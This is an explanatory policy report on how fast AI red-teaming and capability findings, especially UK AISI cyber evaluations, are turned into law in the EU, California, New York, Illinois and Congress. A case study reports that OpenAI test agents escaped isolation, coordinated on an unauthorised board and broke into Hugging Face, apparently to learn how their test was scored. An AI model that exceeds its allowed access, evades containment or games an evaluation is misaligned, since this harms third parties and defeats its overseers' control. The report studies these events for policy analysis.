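# Can legislators keep pace with AI red-teaming findings and turn them into workable regulation?

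## Red-teaming, lawmaking and the gap between them

Red-teaming an AI model means deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully or fail, so that someone can fix or report the weakness. Governments began to base rules on it in 2023 and 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers of the most powerful models to red-team them and give the government the results. The European Union's AI Act requires "adversarial testing" of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Andrew Eichen, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that red-teaming is appealing because no simple numerical standard fits a system that can produce almost any text, but a regulator can list the outcomes it fears most and have testers look for them. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier developers (the companies that train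 the most capable general-purpose models), and members of the US Congress have introduced bills.

A red team can discover a new way to misuse a model within days or weeks, while a statute usually takes a year or more to pass and longer to take effect. Developers can often patch a single flaw before a committee could schedule a hearing on it, so not every finding needs a statute. Legislators need red-teamers to show them the wider pattern, including whether models now give real help with causing severe harm and whether companies act on what their own tests find.

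Legislators face a problem with evidence as well as speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for firm evidence. The companies that a law would bind also hold much of the evidence. They know which safety problems arose during development and how a model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this information private.

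### What a red team does

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to a Prussian tabletop war game of 1812 in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. In American simulations during the Cold War, the red team played the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to probe classified computer systems. Red-teaming now has a fairly settled meaning in cybersecurity, where people with hacking skills try to break into a particular target. Its meaning in AI is looser. When CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, brought testers and officials together in December 2024, participants acknowledged that AI red-teaming had no best practices. Practitioners also disagree about what counts as "breaking" a model.

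Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, studied six exercises on models such as GPT-4 and Claude and drew up a list of questions for future teams. Read in order, the questions roughly describe how an exercise runs. The team first decides which version of the model to test, with which safeguards in place, and whether to test it before or after release. It then chooses a threat model, the risk it will look for, which can be as broad as "harmful behaviour" or as narrow as whether the model will give out a recipe for explosives. It decides what counts as success, recruits its members, and settles how much time, computing power and access they get. The testers then probe the model by hand or use another AI model to generate the attempts. Afterwards they record their findings, and the organisers decide who may read them, what the developer should change and who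 will check that the change worked.

The last step, which is to track each problem, rank it, fix it and confirm that the fix causes no new trouble, is easy to skip. Majumdar and colleagues argue that without it, red-teaming is a performance. The early choices matter just as much. Feffer and colleagues found that some testers on a time limit kept returning to the kind of harm that was easiest to provoke. A legislator who reads that a red team found nothing alarming about biological weapons would want to know whether anyone qualified had looked, and for how long.

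Developers run their own red teams and hire outside specialists before releasing a model. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models, largely by agreement with the developers. Academics and independent security researchers test whatever systems they can access, sometimes without permission. Developers usually summarize their findings in the transparency report, often called a system card, that they publish with a new model. Government institutes issue reports, and academics write papers.

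Much of what red-teamers find stays private. Feffer and colleagues examined six cases and found that the organisers of only three had published specific examples of the bad behaviour they provoked. In one of those three, the developer Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks. In a separate exercise, Anthropic withheld its national-security findings as too sensitive. Withholding instructions for causing harm is reasonable, but it means outsiders have to take the developer's word. There was no standard for disclosure at the time. Several jurisdictions have since written transparency and incident-reporting rules, but Bengio and colleagues think these are too recent for anyone to know how useful they are.

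### Capabilities, safeguards and uplift

People use "red-teaming" for two kinds of test. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, and testers often run it with the safeguards off to see the model's best performance. A safeguard test measures whether the model's refusals and filters hold against someone determined to get around them. CSET notes that people often use the terms interchangeably in practice, and suggests that, to test safeguards, testers run the exercise on a guarded and an unguarded version of the same model and compare the results.

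Anyone drafting a law needs this comparison to judge how serious a jailbreak is. If the unguarded model is no help to a would-be poisoner, a user who talks it out of its refusals gains little, and a news story about the trick overstates the danger. If the unguarded model is very helpful, public safety depends on the safeguards, and the same trick is serious. A legislator who hears only that testers "broke" the model cannot tell which case this is. A statute about particular loopholes would also be out of date almost at once, because a developer may close them in its next update. A dangerous capability (an ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or autonomous cyberattack) will probably still be there in the next model, and stronger.

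Even a real capability may have little practical effect. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's success at a harmful task compared with other tools such as web search. A model that recites facts from a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. CSET points out that uplift in a cyberattack depends on the attacker's existing skill, the network under attack and how the attacker uses the model, and that testing the model alone provides no information about the network.

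Developers tie test results to decisions through a safety framework, a published document on how the company tests for severe risks and what it does at each level of risk. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Under these frameworks, a developer adds certain protections if tests show a certain capability or cannot rule it out. In 2025, several companies' tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so the companies released the models with additional safeguards. They acted within weeks or months of the finding, with no legislature involved. But the companies wrote most of these commitments themselves and can change them.

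### From bill to enforcement

In the United States, a legislator introduces a bill, and committees take evidence and amend it. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the governor (or, for a bill in Congress, the president) to sign or veto. In the European Union, the Commission proposes a text, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, negotiate a final version.

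A bill becomes law when it is signed, but nobody has to comply until its effective date, which may be months or years later. Large statutes often have several such dates. Many also leave the details to an agency, which drafts rules, takes public comments and issues a final version, or, in the EU, to experts and officials who work out codes of practice and technical standards. Enforcement comes last, when a regulator or attorney general investigates a company and seeks a penalty. A court may then have to decide what the statute's words mean, so a law can be in force for a long time before anyone is sure what its central phrase requires.

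Andrew Askland's introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), explains that legislators enact principles, regulators turn them into rules and judges apply the rules to particular disputes. He argues that all three need the facts. A judge who misunderstands a technology, for example, will misapply even a good principle to it.

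### Four delays

The gap between a red-team finding and a working rule is easier to think about in pieces:

- From finding to lawmaker. This runs from the moment a tester establishes something to the moment a legislator hears of it in a form that he or she can use.
- From lawmaker to statute. This covers drafting, hearings, lobbying, votes and signature.
- From statute to application. This covers the wait for the effective date, the writing of detailed rules and the first enforcement.
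- From application to obsolescence. This is the time a rule lasts before it stops fitting the models it governs.

Legislators want rules to stay current for a long time and the other delays to be short, but a measure that helps with one can hurt another. Precise technical definitions let a company know on the first day what it must do but become outdated quickly, while broad language lasts longer but leaves everyone waiting for guidance. A duty to disclose test results gets findings to lawmakers sooner but does not make them vote any faster.

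### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

The 2011 volume popularised the term "pacing problem" for the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. In his chapter, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues that the gap is widening because science has accelerated while legislatures, agencies and courts have slowed down. Some technologies are left with obsolete rules and others with none.

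One of his examples shows a drafting error rather than a failure to keep pace. The US Congress tied deadlines for cleaner air to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for a change in that standard, even though the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to revise it periodically. Enforcing the deadlines as written would therefore have become absurd. A careful drafter would have caught the mistake. Some apparent pacing problems are probably drafting errors like this one, which is encouraging because drafting is easier to improve than the speed of a legislature. AI law could easily repeat the mistake with a compute threshold, the number of training operations above which a statute applies.

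David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, identified a harder problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society could still control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Companies have invested by then, and users have come to rely on the product. AI may already be approaching that stage, since Bengio and colleagues put the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more.

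A legislature that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because it would not know what to pass. The best argument for taking red-teaming seriously as a tool of government is that it produces knowledge about harms before they happen, while the technology is still easy to control. How much it reveals is uncertain, because tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use.

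Collingridge did not think the dilemma hopeless. Genus and Stirling explain that he wanted decision-makers to expect error, keep several options open and prefer decisions they could later correct. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, goes further in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), arguing from the historical record that the dilemma is often manageable. Regulators were late to control car exhaust, but they largely caught up because they understood pollution even where the engines were new. Nobody could reliably calculate the risk of a rare disaster in nuclear power or civil aviation, so safety came from layers of redundancy in a few facilities run by competent operators.

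It is doubtful how far this reassurance applies to AI. Parson himself counts AI among the hard cases, technologies so loosely defined that a rule may easily cover the wrong things. He also concedes that catching up late is a success only if the damage done in the meantime can be reversed. However, training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few companies can do it, and in that one respect frontier AI is more like nuclear power than smartphones. The resemblance weakens once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to copy and modify.

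### Duties that do not name the technology

The main reply is that legislators can keep a law from going out of date by writing general duties instead of describing the technology closely, such as duties to test for dangerous capabilities, publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents. A duty to guard against help with biological weapons covers even methods of attack that nobody has invented yet. Marchant's remedies include sunset clauses (which make a law expire unless legislators renew it), periodic reviews, faster rule-making and "principles-based regulation", which is the subject of a chapter by Marchant and Carter (2011), *Principles-Based Regulation and Emerging Technology*.

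It is a good reply, but it shifts some of the delay to whoever decides what counts as adequate testing this year. Companies have to wait for guidance if that is a regulator, and may have to wait for a lawsuit if it is a court. Parson favours giving technically competent bodies more of this authority, with controls that they can tighten or loosen as they learn. He acknowledges that this would leave elected legislators with less power and raise hard questions about who holds the experts to account.

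Vague duties are also easy to satisfy on paper. The Biden order described red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find an AI system's weaknesses. Feffer and colleagues complain that this left open which risks a team should look for, who should be on it and how it should report its findings, so a company could do very little and still claim to have complied. Specifying these details carries a risk too. They cite an older warning from the security literature that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may hear less about the flaws. A company that expects a regulator to read the results has some reason to hope its testers find fewer weaknesses, even though the testers' aim is to find as many as possible.

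## How fast findings arrive and how long laws take

The pace of findings is clearest in cybersecurity, because a model usually either reaches its target in a hacking test or fails. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. California, New York and Illinois wrote their laws on frontier developers over the same years, so the pace of findings and the pace of lawmaking are fairly easy to compare.

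### Doubling times for cyber tasks

AISI keeps a suite of narrow hacking tasks, 95 of them according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In each task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the institute uses the results to work out a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed real experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

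In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gave ministers and the public the same figure. By February 2026 AISI's internal estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

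The drop from 8 to 4.7 months was partly a correction to AISI's estimate of earlier progress, since most of the period behind the February estimate had already passed by November. A legislator who relied on the official figure over the winter would have underestimated the speed of progress.

The newest estimates are also the least certain. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text each model could process per task. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The earlier trend is more reliable because leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

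Other researchers have reached similar numbers. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models against ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculates that results from METR, a non-profit that measures the same thing for software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. These groups used different tasks and success rates, so their agreement on "a few months" is more informative than any exact figure.

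### Two simulated networks

A real intruder has to complete many steps in sequence. To test whether AI models can do this, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI thinks a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, was the first model to finish. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

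By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, of an industrial site, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier version had failed every time. A lawmaker relying on the April result would have been out of date within weeks, with no new model name or product launch to signal the change.

The Last Ones was an easy target in some ways, since it had no defenders and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. So AISI spent five months on a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Engadget). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported on December 1, 2026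 that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* puts the counts at 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The "five hours" in the headlines was the newer model's fastest run.

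Help Net Security also lists reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and one important Windows protection was turned off. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models start from a better position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

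Still, it is hard to dispute that models are getting better at security tasks. The security company Irregular tests them on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

Testers evidently struggle to keep pace with AI too. AISI spent five months building a test that a model solved the first time the institute used it. If a legislator had written The Last Ones into a bill in April as the official measure of a dangerous model, the test would have been little use by December for telling the strongest models apart.

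Capabilities also spread to models with openly released weights. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI made these comparisons before the newest jumps in capability, so the gap may have widened again. If it has not, a law can influence the handful of companies that hold a new capability for only a few months before others have it too.

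### From first text to application

The table gives dates for six legislative efforts. The last column shows the time from the first published text to the day the main duties for frontier or general-purpose models begin to apply.

| Measure | First text | Legislature's approval | Signature or veto | Main duties apply | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | March–May 2024 | Signed June 2024 | August 2025 for general-purpose models | About 51 months |
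| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | August 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never | – |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | Signed September 29, 2025 | January 2026 | About 12 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | June 2025 | Signed December 19, 2025 | January 1, 2027 | About 22 months |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 24, 2025 (as a bill on loans) | May 29, 2026 | Signed July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027; audits January 1, 2028 | About 23 months |
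| Federal FRONTIER Act | June 4, 2026 (draft); introduced July 23, 2026 | None | None | Not law | – |

Several of these totals are misleading on their own. SB 53's short total leaves out most of 2024, which its author, Senator Scott Wiener, spent on SB 1047, a more demanding bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. California needed about 23 months from the first text of SB 1047 to the day SB 53 took effect. SB 53 could take effect soon after it was enacted partly because it required little that was new, and a company that already publishes a safety framework does not need two years to prepare for a duty to publish one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the modest state bills that mirrored industry practice became law while the more demanding ones failed.

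The Illinois figure is misleading in the other direction. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shows that SB 315 began as an amendment to a law on predatory lending. The Senate passed the AI version on May 21, 2026, and the bill cleared the legislature eight days later. The law will take effect little more than seven months after that Senate vote. However, the most novel duty, an annual independent audit for the largest developers, starts a year after that, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

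The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in about three months, less time than AISI needed to build Zero Energy, but the bill then waited six months for a signature. A New York governor has 30 days to act on a bill when the legislature is out of session, but IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains that this period starts only when she asks for the bill. Governor Hochul used nearly all the time available to her. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the state's practice of "chapter amendments", in which a governor negotiates changes to a bill that has already passed. The text of the RAISE Act was still changing almost seven months after the vote, as legislators introduced its chapter amendment on January 6, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency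 Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

Europe took longest. The Commission published its proposal more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and CSIS says negotiators scrambled in 2023 to adapt the text to generative models. The delay had one benefit, because a faster legislature would have finished the original version and then had to reopen it. Parts of the Act still do not apply. An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

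### What 18 months does to a capability

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the Act applies from January 2027, about 18 months later. A capability that doubles every seven months, roughly the pace METR measured for software tasks over 2019–2025, would grow about 6-fold in that time. One that doubles every four months, close to the recent estimates, would grow about 23-fold. If a model could handle 16-minute tasks at the start of that period, its successors would handle tasks of about an hour and a half by the end at the slower pace, and about six hours at the faster one.

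Models became much better at hacking between the RAISE Act's introduction and the date it applies. When sponsors introduced the Act in March 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. When Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, four months after the governor signed the Act, it succeeded at 73% of them. By December 2026, a month before the Act applies, models were breaking into a hardened network by routes its builders had not planned. Engadget reports that the NCSC now advises British organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

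The 23-fold increase is in the length of tasks, and a six-hour intrusion is not 23 times as harmful as a 16-minute one. The increase therefore doesn't mean that the RAISE Act will be 23 times too weak on the day it takes effect. AISI also warns that an exponential trend fitted to past results may not continue.

A duty to test still applies as models become more capable. The Act requires the largest developers to publish plans for handling severe risks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. From January, those duties will cover whatever models the companies have at that point.

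During the 18-month wait, companies could release stronger models without being subject to the duty. The wait matters less than its length suggests, because the big developers were already under similar obligations for the last year of it. SB 53 has applied in California since January 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's amendments largely aligned the RAISE Act with it. People who wanted New York to require more than California does have the strongest complaint about the delay.

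### Intimate images: from Grok to a European ban

In early 2026, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexual images. Users posted the results in public, so no red team was needed to establish the problem.

The European Union responded through the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025, before the Grok episode, mainly to postpone and simplify other duties under the AI Act. Lawmakers added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The law entered into force on July 27, and the ban applies from December 2, 2026 (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The binding rule took effect about 11 months after the scandal, but the ban is only days old, so it is too early to tell whether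 regulators can enforce it.

This was very fast by the standards of the AI Act. The ban benefited from an unusual deadline that had little to do with intimate images. The Omnibus also postponed high-risk duties that were due to begin on August 2, 2026, and if Parliament and Council had kept arguing into the autumn, companies would have faced those duties even though both institutions wanted to delay them.

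### Claude Mythos Preview: from April to June 2026

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview from the start. CSIS traces the political reaction to reports that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in the major operating systems without human help. AISI's tests provided independent evidence that it could also carry out a long attack on a weak network.

The White House had until then opposed new rules on AI development, but within weeks it was considering whether the government should examine the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke publicly of an executive order that would require companies to prove models safe first. The government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. It already had agreements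 with Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years* reports that in June the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI could outpace existing cyber defences within months.

The president issued the order the same month, about two months after the model's announcement, but the arrangement it set up was voluntary. The government did take one compulsory step, an export-control directive on June 12 that blocked foreigners' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model. It could act that quickly because it used powers it already had.

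The executive branch heard about a test result, understood it and acted within a season, which is the best support for the view that officials can keep up with findings. But it did not create a general duty that outlasts the administration's interest, which only Congress could have done. AISI had also already published the stronger results for the newer version of the model in May, before the order came out.

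### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an OpenAI test of dangerous cyber capabilities caused a real incident. The test used large numbers of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, which were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. Between July 11 and 13, a group of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for much of the industry. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

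Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible and published its account the next day. On July 23 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors from both parties. The bill would require developers to publish information about their models and report serious incidents, and would require larger developers to undergo independent audits.

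The bill came one week after the disclosure, but its core was taken from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft of June 4. The sponsors had spent the seven weeks since then revising that draft, and the break-in became public only in the last of those weeks. They cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days in the draft to 72 hours in the bill. The Hugging Face incident clearly drew attention to their work, but whether it prompted the shorter deadline is unclear.

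After that the pace slowed. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that, as of December 1, Trahan was still rewriting the bill, Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, and she was considering going ahead without him. The two versions differ on how far federal law should override state law, and the break-in did not settle that disagreement. Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, has not become law either. Bills that have not passed die when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs after the new Congress begins in January.

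In November, more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues say it is meant partly to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and advise Congress. That could help lawmakers hear about findings sooner, but it would do much less to advance a bill whose sponsors disagree about state law.

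### Why some responses were quick

Officials acted within days or weeks when the action committed them to little. The NCSC published guidance on the same day as the Zero Energy result, and Haigh acknowledged that none of the advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Introducing a bill is also easy, since two members can do it without persuading anyone else. Of the three cases, only the one about intimate images has produced new binding legislation, and it took the longest.

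A visible victim helps get a subject onto the agenda. People whose photographs had been misused could explain the harm to any legislator without a technical briefing, and Hugging Face could describe an actual intrusion. But a victim is not always necessary. The White House responded to Mythos Preview because of what it might do in the wrong hands. A victim is also not always enough, as the FRONTIER Act shows.

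The European ban's narrowness probably mattered more to its passage. Legislators could describe the forbidden result in a sentence, and hardly anyone wanted to defend it. They did not have to decide how capable a model must be before the rule applies, who would test the model, or what counts as an adequate test. Most findings about dangerous capabilities raise all these questions, so the intimate-image case is a poor guide to how quickly a legislature could respond to, say, a new result on biological weapons.

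Having a text ready helped in both Brussels and Washington. The European ban was part of a law already under negotiation, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had a draft to revise when the news broke. But only the Omnibus had to pass by a certain date. Three cases are too few to separate these causes with any confidence, but they suggest that legislators should settle definitions and disputes over state law before an incident occurs. A committee that has done this can use the incident to get a vote, while one that starts drafting afterward will probably miss the period when its colleagues are paying attention.

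## How findings reach lawmakers and how bills change before they pass

METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, published their review of the Hugging Face attack on August 26, 2026. By September 15, less than three weeks later, ten House members from both parties were citing it in a letter to their leaders, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. The letter asked the House to take up AI legislation as soon as practicable. That same week, Speaker Mike Johnson cancelled Thursday's votes, and the House left a day early for a recess that ran through the midterm elections, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports.

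### Channels from testers to legislators

Each developer largely decides what to put in its transparency reports. The ten members told their leaders that Congress could not rely on this "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern". They also pointed out that OpenAI did not know for about a week that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Even a scrupulous developer is therefore an incomplete source, because it cannot report incidents it has not noticed.

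Government institutes are more independent, but in the United States they work for the executive branch, which can delay sharing information with Congress and the public. The White House gave a few technology companies an outline of its process for reviewing frontier models before release, but IAPP reported shortly before the election that the White House had not published the details. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued to obtain them.

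Committees can also question companies directly. On August 10 Rep. Casar (2026) and colleagues asked Johnson to schedule open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. Open hearings put the answers on the public record, unlike private briefings. Private briefings are also common, and the experts at them may disagree, leaving legislators with no technical training to decide whom to believe. Rep. Min has posted an account of one briefing. A former Pentagon official warned the lawmakers that the country could lose its lead in AI if Congress ignored national security concerns. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told them he did not think AI was "going to kill us", though he wanted the government to pay for safety research because so little is known about how the models work.

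Departing employees can describe what a company has chosen not to publish. In September, a former Anthropic researcher accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives". Senator Josh Hawley was already investigating the Hugging Face break-in at the time. Such warnings get attention quickly, but legislators usually cannot check them without documents or a second witness.

Lobbyists tend to object to particular bills, and they keep opposing them after the vote. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, opposed a broad Connecticut AI bill at a hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The industry also spends money on elections. Semafor's *Debatable* notes that Leading the Future, a pro-AI political fund, started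 with $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and an OpenAI cofounder.

### What legislators know about AI

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and its specialists wrote technical studies for committees until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has since taken on some of this work and set up a science and technology team in 2019. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, and fellowship programmes such as TechCongress place technologists in congressional offices.

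A GAO study usually takes months, so it suits lasting questions, such as whether auditors are independent of the companies they audit, better than questions about last week's test result. Under the FRONTIER Act, GAO would report every year on the organisations that verify developers' safety measures and on their independence from the industry, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

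The new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus is supposed to work faster. According to Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), its rapid response will consist of briefings by developers, experts and officials, and members outside the responsible committees will be able to contribute. Seven of the 26 founding members besides the co-chairs are Republicans, which Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, calls notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. But a caucus cannot compel testimony or amend a bill, so it will depend on companies being willing to explain their own failures.

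State legislators often have less help. Many serve part-time with few staff, and Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year. They compensate by sharing work. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican and former Google sales manager, co-chairs a national task force on state AI policy with a Vermont Democrat. CSIS finds that state lawmakers coordinated their bills on frontier developers and that many of the same experts advised governments on both sides of the Atlantic. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for example, helped lead work on the EU's code of practice and co-wrote California's expert report. Borrowing lets a small legislature start from a competent draft, but one group's blind spots can end up in several laws.

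Some members need little help. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsor, is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI. But we can't judge the typical member's expertise from a few careers. Johnson told CNN in September that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building AI to write rules for its development, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. He concluded that any regulation had to be a partnership with the companies. Legislators could just as reasonably decide to hire more experts of their own.

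### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 went further than any frontier AI law since. It would have placed duties on developers, on the operators of the computing clusters where they train models, and on auditors. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, a provision people call a kill switch. Experts told CSIS that even keen supporters of AI safety in Europe would have thought the bill too burdensome at the time.

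Governor Newsom gave a technical reason for vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he argued that this could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later. That law also starts from a compute threshold, and it reserves its main duties for developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. An earlier draft would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers began to pose a catastrophic risk. Legislators dropped that clause, which would have partly met Newsom's objection.

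Newsom also asked three academics and policy experts to lead a study. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill but set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". One that bears directly on red-teaming is that legislators should count adversarial testing, modelling and simulation as evidence and need not wait for harm to occur. The report also favoured more disclosure by companies, protection for whistleblowers, evaluation by outside experts, a system for reporting harmful events, and thresholds that officials can revise.

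The final report came out on June 17, 2025. SB 53 did not originally require developers to hire outside evaluators. Legislators added that requirement in July but removed it before passing the bill in September, so a developer now only has to disclose whether it used outside evaluators. The timing suggests that the report helped supporters of the requirement, though CSIS does not establish this, and recommending outside evaluation is not quite the same as recommending that the law require it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

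### Clauses that survived and clauses that did not

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. Its first version required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but the final text does neither. CSIS attributes the removal of the audit requirement to fierce opposition. The table uses CSIS's comparison to track five clauses across four bills.

| Clause | California SB 1047 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
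|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Duties on computing providers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Compulsory outside audit or evaluation | Yes | Added July 2025, then removed | In first version, then removed | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | In first version, then removed | Yes |
| Loss of control listed as a risk | No | Yes | Added by chapter amendment | Yes |

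The bottom row shows that bargaining can strengthen a bill. SB 53 was the first of these bills to list loss of control, and New York copied that provision. Both states also lowered the death threshold for a catastrophic event from 100 to 50, so more events qualify.

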